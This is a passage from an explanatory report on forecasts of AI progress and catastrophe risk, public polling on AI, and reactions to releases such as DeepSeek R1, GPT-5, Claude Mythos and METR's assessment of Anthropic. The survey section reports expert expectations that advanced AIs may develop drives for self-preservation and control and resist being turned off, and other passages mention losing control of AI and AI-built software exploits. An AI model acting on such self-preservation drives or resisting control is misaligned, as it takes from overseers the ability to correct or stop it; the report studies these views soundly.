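A model could also fail every one of these tasks and still be dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works and doesn't need the near-perfect reliability that an employer does. In another Epoch AI test, a Chinese model that anyone can download built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

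In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, but they add in the rest of the title that abilities "are getting harder to measure". The cost of timing people on long tasks is probably part of the problem. At that rate of doubling, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 270 hours in a year, and timing one skilled person on a single task of that length would take nearly seven working weeks.

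Much important work also has no answer that a computer can check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI companies have made their models better at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. This is harder to do for a task like choosing a research direction, where it may take years to find out whether a choice was good. So even an accurate measurement of coding ability doesn't show how good AI is at the rest of a researcher's job.

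### From capability to catastrophe

A capability can exist for a long time before it changes much. Sarma and colleagues point out that the productivity gains from electricity in American factories came two to four decades after the first factories adopted it. AI may spread much faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and very capable systems might help with their own adoption.

Some harms don't have to wait for wide adoption, because one person with access to a dangerous system may be enough. But there are still several steps between the capability and the harm. Here is an example with made-up numbers. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that AI will become capable of helping someone cause a particular kind of catastrophe. If it does, there is a 50% chance that someone who wants to cause one gets access to it, a 20% chance that this person makes a serious attempt, and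 a 30% chance that society fails to stop the attempt or contain the damage. The chance of the catastrophe is then

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.8%.

Now suppose a test proves that AI has the capability. The 60% becomes 100%, and the total rises to 3%. But if your other three estimates could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true figure could still be anywhere from about 0.4% to 24%, a 64-fold range.

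This calculation covers only one route to catastrophe. The total risk includes all the others, such as people losing control of an AI system without anyone intending harm. The steps in the calculation also affect each other. In the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt, but some of them expected smaller disasters to push governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

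A high test score can also make the later steps look easier than they are, as it did before the Active Site trial.

### How much does faster progress add to the risk?

The panel's forecasts let us estimate how much capability matters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years, once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. The experts' median forecasts were:

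| Catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

To get a single figure for 2100, you need to decide how likely rapid progress is. If you give it a 25% chance, the risk is

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%.

Suppose an impressive new model then persuades you to raise that chance to 50%. The risk becomes

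0.50 × 10% + 0.50 × 2% = 6%.

That large change of mind about AI progress raises the estimated risk of catastrophe by only two percentage points. Even certainty that progress will be rapid would raise it to only 10%.

The calculation makes several simplifications. The 25% and 50% are examples and don't come from the panel. It uses only two scenarios, although progress could easily fall between them. It also treats the two medians as one person's opinion, when different experts may have given them. For example, three experts might put the risk at 2%, 0% and 8% with slow progress, and at 30%, 10% and 8% with rapid progress. The medians are 2% and 10%. If the scenarios were equally likely, those medians would average 6%, but the experts' own averages would be 16%, 5% and 8%, with a median of 8%.

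People also differ widely about the risk in each scenario. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero however fast AI improves has no reason to change that estimate when a new model comes out. By the end of 2030, people should have a good idea of which scenario was more accurate, but they could still disagree about the danger.

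The panel also put the risk of a catastrophe of this size from any cause at 15% by 2100 if progress is rapid. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI with rapid progress, and about 30% with slow progress. Roughly combining these figures gives a risk of about 5% from everything else in both scenarios. So the experts don't seem to expect faster AI progress to protect us much from other disasters, such as natural pandemics.

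### Will AI speed up its own progress?

The chance of rapid progress depends heavily on whether AI can speed up AI research. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps build a better AI, which then helps build the next one even faster. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes the claim that this will happen soon from the claims, often made with it, that it will quickly produce superintelligence and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after. Someone could accept that AI will automate AI research and still expect the effects on the world to take decades.

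Naam is sceptical that the process will run away. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he argues that the feedback would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. A simplified version shows why its strength matters. Suppose every improvement in AI leads to a further improvement one-fifth as large. An initial gain of 1 then produces

1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 1.25,

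so the feedback adds a quarter to the original gain and then dies away. If each improvement led to another of the same size, the process would never stop, and if each led to a larger one, it would accelerate.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's reasons. Data from OpenAI show AI automating only short pieces of research. Each improvement in AI speeds up research by less than the one before, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

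That last reason has become much weaker since Naam wrote in September, because METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, though. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

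Still, a doubling of speed doesn't prove that the process can sustain itself. The next improvement would have to speed up research enough to make up for the remaining problems being harder. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose analysis Smith also summarises, agree that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

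The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will improve at AI research as it has at mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that in both fields researchers can check results and give models thousands of rounds of practice. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he expects superintelligence by 2030. But only some AI research is easy to check, which weakens his argument. METR's staff had to judge the AI-designed tests themselves, and test design was where the models did badly.

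Naam admits that he could be wrong, given how often forecasters have underestimated AI. Even if he is right about self-improvement, AI could still be dangerous. He expects it to improve extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, and people could misuse a very capable system, or lose control of it, without an intelligence explosion. Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, has come to doubt that safety debates should focus on self-improvement.

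### When experts expect AGI

Patel's date is far earlier than those of most experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. In the institute's spring 2026 survey, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates are easy to misquote because they come with a demanding definition of AGI and an important condition.

The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals, at their 2025 level, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job and cost no more than five times as much as a person. A system that beat nearly every lawyer, programmer and scientist but was mediocre at graphic design would not qualify.

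The condition is that AGI arrives this century. Strictly, the question asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. The median of 2050 assumes that it does. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 50% = 40%. Under the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, so the date by which they think AGI is more likely than not is in the late 2050s. (This again combines medians as if they came from one person.)

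The definition of a milestone can affect its predicted date more than the forecaster's beliefs about AI do. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. On Metaculus, where the criteria are easier to meet, the median in early 2026 was about 2033.

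The panel's record of underestimating AI progress is some reason to expect AGI before 2050. But Epoch AI's test is a reason for caution. The definition of AGI covers every office occupation, and the best models still can't do all of the work at one small research group. Neither piece of evidence is enough to replace 2050 with another specific year.

### Whose long-run forecasts should we trust?

If good short-term forecasters shared a view about catastrophe, that would be a reason to take the view seriously. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected short-term forecasts and forecasts of various risks by 2100 from the same people. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the settled questions and compared the groups' long-run forecasts. The correlations between accuracy and long-run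 forecasts were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The domain experts forecast AI progress on benchmarks better than the superforecasters did, but this is only weak evidence about which group's estimate of extinction risk to use. Someone can understand how fast language models improve and still have poor judgement about whether governments would respond in time.

Forecasting skill may still be useful for long-run questions despite this result. Most of the tournament's questions hadn't been resolved yet. If people barely differ in measured skill, or if luck explains much of the difference, a real relationship between skill and beliefs about risk would be hard to find.

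More of the tournament's questions settle in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. The likelihood ratio will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one (0.99/0.91) if he doesn't. Even if he does, the two groups could still disagree about whether AGI is likely to kill anyone.

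The disagreement seems to come more from basic views about what AI is than from the evidence about current models. The 111 AI experts in Field's survey tended to fall into two groups. One sees AI as a tool that people can control, and the other sees future AI as an agent that people may not be able to control. Overall, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, and 35% agreed that we can always turn AIs off if they behave badly. About half (51%) expected sufficiently advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

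The least worried participants were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to study them. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in AI safety, and only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, so the percentages may not be representative. A benchmark score can't settle whether much more advanced systems will resist control. Experiments on how current models behave are more relevant, but people can still disagree about whether the results will hold for far more capable ones.

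### Can governments use these probabilities?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to base policy on. There are no past AI extinctions to count, as an insurer counts car crashes, and no accepted theory from which to calculate the chance of one, as an astronomer calculates an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and forecasters can't build up a track record on an event that has never happened. The tournament's near-zero correlations support this objection, because they remove the most obvious way to decide whose judgement to trust.

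People who defend these estimates reply that governments have to decide anyway, and that a government which ignores the risk is acting as if it were low. A simple calculation shows what this means. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth. It is worth the money if

0.1 × (chance of disaster) × $10 trillion > $10 billion,

which is true when the chance is above 1%. A government that rejects the measure purely on cost is implicitly betting that the chance is below 1%, even if it never mentions a probability.

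This reply shows that doing nothing involves a judgement about risk, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate more reliable. How much that matters depends on the policy. The $10 billion measure would be worthwhile at 2%, 10% or 99%, so people who disagree greatly about the risk could still support it. A measure that costs $1 trillion and would halve the risk is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is above 20%. The panel's median experts would reject it in both scenarios and Yampolskiy would support it, and there is no good way to show whose estimate is right. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore much stronger against expensive policies, and they favour measures that would help even if the risk were negligible.

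Sarma and colleagues would prefer governments to spend less time arguing about probabilities. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is, and Sarma and colleagues suggest treating AGI the same way. They also want forecasters to compare what would happen under different policies, because a government can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether its actions would change that chance.

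They recommend deciding in advance which developments would trigger a change of plan. One of their examples is AI completing several-week software projects without human help. METR's longest horizon in November was 27 hours, or between three and four working days, and that was only at a 50% success rate. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will pass two working weeks in under six months.

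## What does the public expect, and what changes its level of concern?

Most Americans say they are worried about AI when asked, but few rank it among the country's biggest problems, and they expect it to advance more slowly than experts do. Their concern rose sharply in the months after ChatGPT's launch. Since then, one long-running measure of concern has barely changed even though models have become far better, but fears about jobs have grown a lot.

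### Worry, priority and probability

A September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a Quinnipiac University poll the same month, 38% of people were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*).

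That total of 73% doesn't measure how likely people think extinction is, since somebody who puts the chance at 1% could sensibly be very concerned about it. The wording also matters. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, only 41% were concerned that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race, even though AI is a technology. "Will cause" is a stronger claim than "could potentially threaten", and naming AI gives people something specific to worry about.

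People can also worry about something without making it a priority. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two. This means roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction made AI a priority, compared with about 5% of everyone else. These numbers are rounded, but expecting extinction seems to make almost no difference to whether a voter treats AI as a leading issue.

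Some of these voters may think extinction is centuries away, or that no politician can prevent it. Others may have answered "likely" without much thought. Even fewer people choose AI when they can name only one problem. At the end of 2025, about 0.6% of Americans named computers or technology as the country's top problem.

Members of the public often sound less alarmed than experts when the Forecasting Research Institute asks them for probabilities and dates. They put the chance of a major AI-driven disaster by 2050 at little more than half the experts' figure, and their forecast for when AI will reliably complete eight-hour software tasks was seven years later than the experts'. Yet in spring 2026 the institute found that only 42% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

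These answers can be consistent, because many of the things people fear about AI wouldn't count as a disaster in that survey. Two-thirds of the public and 68% of the experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that job loss was the most common fear in every state, at 64% overall. "Cognitive dependency" was second overall, at 56%. Someone who fears a slow loss of work and independence can be very pessimistic about AI and still think a deadly accident is unlikely.

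### Before and after ChatGPT

The best way to see whether opinion has changed is to ask the same question repeatedly, because comparing different polls can mislead. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* found that 63% held this view in February 2026, close to the 64% in September's AP-NORC poll. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. If the unsure respondents are excluded, the February figure rises to 75%, and the comparison would suggest that concern had fallen.

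Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It reports the results in *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
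| Summer 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs", which Roser notes is slightly different from the current wording. Pew Research Center nevertheless treats the results as one trend.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about two weeks before the second survey. Concern hadn't risen by then, but it jumped 14 points over the next eight months. Several events could explain the jump. The most obvious is ChatGPT's launch, which introduced so many people to AI so quickly. But OpenAI also released GPT-4 during those months, and well-known researchers publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. With only one survey before the jump and one after it, we can't tell how much came from using chatbots and how much from reading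 about them.

Public concern has been steady since 2023, which counts against the idea that each new model alarms people. Between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, for example, AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and improved greatly at programming, but the share of people who were more concerned than excited rose by only two points. The 2026 survey alone has a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so this rise could easily be chance.

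However, the question can only detect people switching answers, not changes in how strongly they feel. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 would give the same answer in 2026 even if they had become terrified.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Answers to questions about harm and jobs changed much more over the past year. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) and GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* compare Quinnipiac University's polls from April 2025 and March 2026. Gallup and Bentley University run a similar survey each year, most recently in May.

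| Question | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% | 55% |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 56% | 70% |
| AI will make my own job obsolete (Quinnipiac) | 21% | 30% |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs (Gallup) | 73% | 79% |
| AI does more harm than good, ages 18 to 29 (Gallup) | 36% | 47% |

The share of all adults who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40%, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Attitudes had been improving for the previous two years while the models kept getting better, which suggests that more capable AI doesn't automatically make people more worried.

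YouGov (2026) found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026 in the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, which was 63% in February. Companies released several important models in that period, including GPT-5.2 in December. If YouGov's and Quinnipiac's respondents changed their minds at about the same time, most of the rise that Quinnipiac found came either before September or in the few weeks before its March poll. This inference is rough because the pollsters ask different questions and recruit people differently.

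Fear for jobs is a plausible reason why people have become more negative about AI. Some of the biggest changes were in answers to questions about jobs, and companies had been publicly attributing layoffs to AI. In Gallup's survey, opinion worsened fastest among young adults, who are often looking for their first job. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also connects young people's growing concern with their expectations about jobs. But people who already dislike AI may be quicker to believe that it will destroy jobs, and news about layoffs could have affected both opinions. The polls show that fear for jobs and negative views of AI increased together, but they can't show whether one caused the other.

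### Does using AI make people less worried?

Personal use of AI rose quickly while attitudes toward it worsened. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who used AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November. The share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%.

The people who use AI most are the least likely to view it negatively. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026. It found that 46% of people who didn't use AI had negative views of it, compared with 47% of light users and 34% of heavy users.

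Even if heavy use really does improve people's opinions, it would have had little effect on the national figures. Suppose the 13% of Americans who stopped being non-users in 2025 had all become heavy users and adopted heavy users' opinions. The share of the population with a negative view would have fallen by

0.13 × (46 − 34) ≈ 1.6 percentage points.

Quinnipiac's measure of harm rose by 11 points over roughly the same period, so something else must have had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Heavy use may not improve opinions at all, because people who already like AI are more likely to use it. To tell whether use changes opinions, a pollster would need to follow the same people as they started using AI.

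Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to be more afraid of what AI will do in future. Within the US, however, heavy users are less negative than other people. Countries also differ in many other ways, including how much people trust their governments and how easily they could find another job. American opinion isn't typical. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, writes that people with positive feelings about AI outnumbered those with negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled.

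### Politics and the news

Democrats and Republicans may react differently to the same new models. In late May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a five-point gap. Labow reports that the AP-NORC poll four months later found 76% and 54%, a 22-point gap. The polls were worded differently, but that would probably affect both parties similarly. In another September poll, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found a large gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

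Party leaders may have contributed to this. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump had opposed slowing AI down because of competition with China, even as leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown. Data centres had also become an issue in major election campaigns. Voters who hadn't thought much about AI could have taken their opinion from politicians they trusted. If so, the reaction to a new model would depend partly on who was warning about it. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from comparing separate polls. Large majorities in both parties still wanted the government to keep AI under human control.

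One survey happened to run shortly before and after OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a major AI achievement, in early September 2026. In August, Anthropic asked a large sample of US adults whether AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and 39% of those with an opinion said yes. When the polling company Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults later in September, the figure was 44%, according to a Korean summary of the research, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

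Five points is more than chance would usually produce with samples this large, and an achievement in mathematics might well make a Nobel-level discovery seem closer. But this was the largest change in the survey, and with many questions, at least one is likely to move noticeably by chance. The economic growth implied by the median person's answers for 2030 rose only from 5.4% to 5.6%. Other AI news that month could also explain the difference, and many respondents may never have heard of Navier–Stokes.

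To measure the effect of the news itself, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read about either the result or something else, then question both groups immediately and again some weeks later. If those who read about the result were five points more optimistic than the others on the first day but no different after a month, the news would have had little lasting effect. Annual polls can't detect a reaction that fades so quickly. Pew Research Center's results would look flat even if every major release alarmed the public, as long as people were calm again before the next survey.

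### Forecasters changed their minds more than the public

In summer 2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how much AI would affect society by 2040. It used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to compare the importance of technologies. Credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (a technology of the century), agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10. Participants gave a probability for each level, and the institute used these to calculate an average.

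| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved almost six times as far as the public. They started closer to the public than to the experts, but by spring they were much closer to the experts. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely result rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from credit cards to electricity.

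Individuals changed their forecasts more than these averages suggest. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast. After nine months of the same news, 15% (about 40 people) had moved up by more than a level and 11% (about 29 people) had moved down by more than a level.

The people who follow AI most closely changed their forecasts more than the public did, perhaps because they noticed more of what was happening. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that headlines sway ordinary people more than professionals. The public's average might still hide a lot of movement in both directions, though, as the experts' did. Steady forecasts can also be inaccurate, and educated members of the public were much less accurate than the other participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

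The public also seems to have changed its mind more about whether AI is good than about how important it will be. Over roughly the same months, Quinnipiac's respondents became much more likely to expect harm, while the panel's public participants raised their estimate of AI's importance by less than a tenth of a level. The two surveys involved different people, and their scales aren't directly comparable. But someone who thinks AI will be as important as credit cards can easily go from expecting it to be mostly useful to expecting it to be mostly harmful.

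### Anthropic's staff and the public

The US public and Anthropic employees largely agree about what AI can already do, but disagree much more about what it will do next. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees for *The AI expectations gap* (2026), asking when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. Because the groups differ less about AI's current abilities, showing people the latest models may do little to bring their expectations closer together.

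| Expectation for 2030 | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work | 5% | Over half |

(The last two rows cover only US adults with jobs.)

The two groups' answers weren't directly comparable. Morning Consult recruited the US adults from people who had volunteered for online surveys. Roser leaves such polls out of his comparison because they can be badly wrong. For example, one found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew Research Center got 3% when it asked people it had recruited at random. The US adults could answer "don't know", while Anthropic's staff could only skip a question. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% of the adults chose "don't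 know", and the analysis left them out. Counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%.

But no plausible correction would close the 52-point gap on the Nobel question. Sacher and colleagues think the gap is partly due to the groups' different experience of AI. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that it cuts a task to a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. In both groups, people who thought AI would do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

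The researchers also used an economic model to calculate the growth each person's answers implied. The median for 2030 was 5.4% among US adults and 17.1% among staff. Even 5.4% would be about twice the normal US rate, so the public's answers also imply a large economic change. But respondents didn't predict these rates themselves, and many might reject them if they saw the calculation.

Some of the difference in expectations about work may come from the two groups having different jobs rather than from disagreement about AI. Many Anthropic employees write software, which AI does unusually well, while the national sample includes nurses, drivers and builders. A programmer who expects AI to cover 75% of the job and a nurse who expects 28% could both be right. The Nobel question is a better test of disagreement because both groups were predicting the same thing.

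The staff's optimism could come from seeing new models early, from the kind of person who applies to Anthropic, or from working with colleagues who think the same way. Anthropic could learn more by asking new employees the same questions in their first week and again a year later.

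## How have reactions to new models and reports held up?

People who drew sweeping conclusions from AI news within days have usually been wrong, while those who kept to what tests had measured have done better. Investors and commentators misread DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, and that August critics wrongly took GPT-5 as a sign that progress had stalled. The alarm in spring 2026 about Claude Mythos' hacking ability had a sound basis. Forecasters disagree about whether the reaction to METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic went too far, and it is too early to judge.

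### DeepSeek R1 and the fall in chip shares

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers). Anyone could download it, and it scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost less than $6 million.

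A week later, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% in a day. The company lost nearly $600 billion in value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any US company. Investors reasoned that if a good model needed so little computing power, AI companies would buy fewer chips. Many commentators also concluded that the United States had lost its lead over China.

The cost figure left out salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips, so it wasn't comparable with American companies' total spending. R1 had also caught up with an older model, o1, which OpenAI had released in preview on 12 September 2024, just over four months earlier. OpenAI released a newer reasoning model, o3-mini, 11 days after R1.

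Neither conclusion held up. By the summer Nvidia was worth more than before its shares fell, and AI companies were still buying as many chips as they could. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the best Chinese models about four months behind the leading American ones, almost exactly the gap between the releases of the o1 preview and R1. So R1 was good evidence that Chinese companies could follow American ones closely, but not that they had overtaken them.

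The timing of the fall is also odd. US markets had been open for four days since the release, and DeepSeek had already published its results. Little new information about the model seems to have come out between the release and the fall, but far more people had heard of it by then.

### GPT-5 and the claim that progress had stalled

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many people had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and some declared that AI progress had stalled when they got a modest improvement over o3. A month later, Zvi Mowshowitz argued against this view in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025). One reader agreed that progress was rapid but was "more sure of LLMs [large language models] not scaling to AGI than ever".

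Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, looked at time horizons instead. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every 135 days so far that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. That pace was about 50% faster than the historical rate, although Greenblatt thought a single jump with o3 might explain the difference.

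Greenblatt still moved the forecast later, because at the start of the year Greenblatt had thought progress might be much faster than that. In the fast case, the horizon would have reached eight hours by August, and no model was close. Greenblatt cut the probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. Anyone who read only that the forecast had moved later could easily have taken it as support for the claim of a stall, even though the measurements behind it showed a speed-up.

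A reader asked whether Greenblatt was giving one release too much weight, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. Greenblatt replied on Redwood Research's blog that most of the change came from the whole year's evidence and that the release was just an occasion to write it up.

The predicted stall in AI progress did not happen. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of capability and checked which curve best predicted results that had not been used to fit it. By April 2026, three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributed to reasoning models.

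Greenblatt's own forecast also turned out too slow. It had the horizon doubling every 170 days and reaching two weeks of work around the start of 2028. Counting two weeks as 80 hours, that path implies a horizon on 20 November 2026 of

80 ÷ 2^(407/170) ≈ 15 hours,

because the start of 2028 was 407 days away. On that date Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours, though on harder tasks, so the comparison is rough. The eight-hour horizon that Greenblatt had thought possible by August 2025 seems to have arrived about six months later, with Claude Opus 4.6.

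Greenblatt's measurements were a good answer to people who thought progress had stopped. But the 15% estimate for 2029 now looks too low. It came from treating seven months of slower progress than hoped as evidence about the next three years.

### Claude Mythos and hacking

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't release it to the public. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that only selected organisations would get it at first. It wanted these organisations, which included makers of widely used software, to fix their products before attackers had similar tools. The announcement alarmed people well beyond the AI industry.

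Tests supported the claim about the model's ability. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could carry out a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish, though only on some attempts and against a network that nobody was defending. Organisations with early access found and fixed many real flaws. METR also measured an 80% time horizon for Mythos that was about twice the previous record.

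Restricting access gave defenders only a temporary advantage, since anyone could download the Chinese model that attacked Firefox in Epoch AI's test later that year. It is harder to say whether the alarm about harm was justified, because the FBI hasn't yet published its figure for 2026 cybercrime losses.

Mythos also started an argument about whether AI progress as a whole had sped up. On Anthropic's capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, a line from Claude Opus 4.6 in February to Mythos in April rises more than four times as steeply as the earlier trend. But two models released two months apart are weak evidence of how later ones will perform. Mowshowitz describes the opposite reading, in which Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. He thinks that was a reasonable interpretation of the publicly released models, but Anthropic's unreleased models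 later ruled it out. In the autumn, when METR had more models to work with, it estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, less than half of what the line through Mythos had suggested.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free access to Anthropic's models.

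METR compared the growth in scores on Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 with the growth between March 2024 and October 2025, and the result depended on how it made the comparison.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |
| Main calculation from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
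| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks and so may not apply to messier work.

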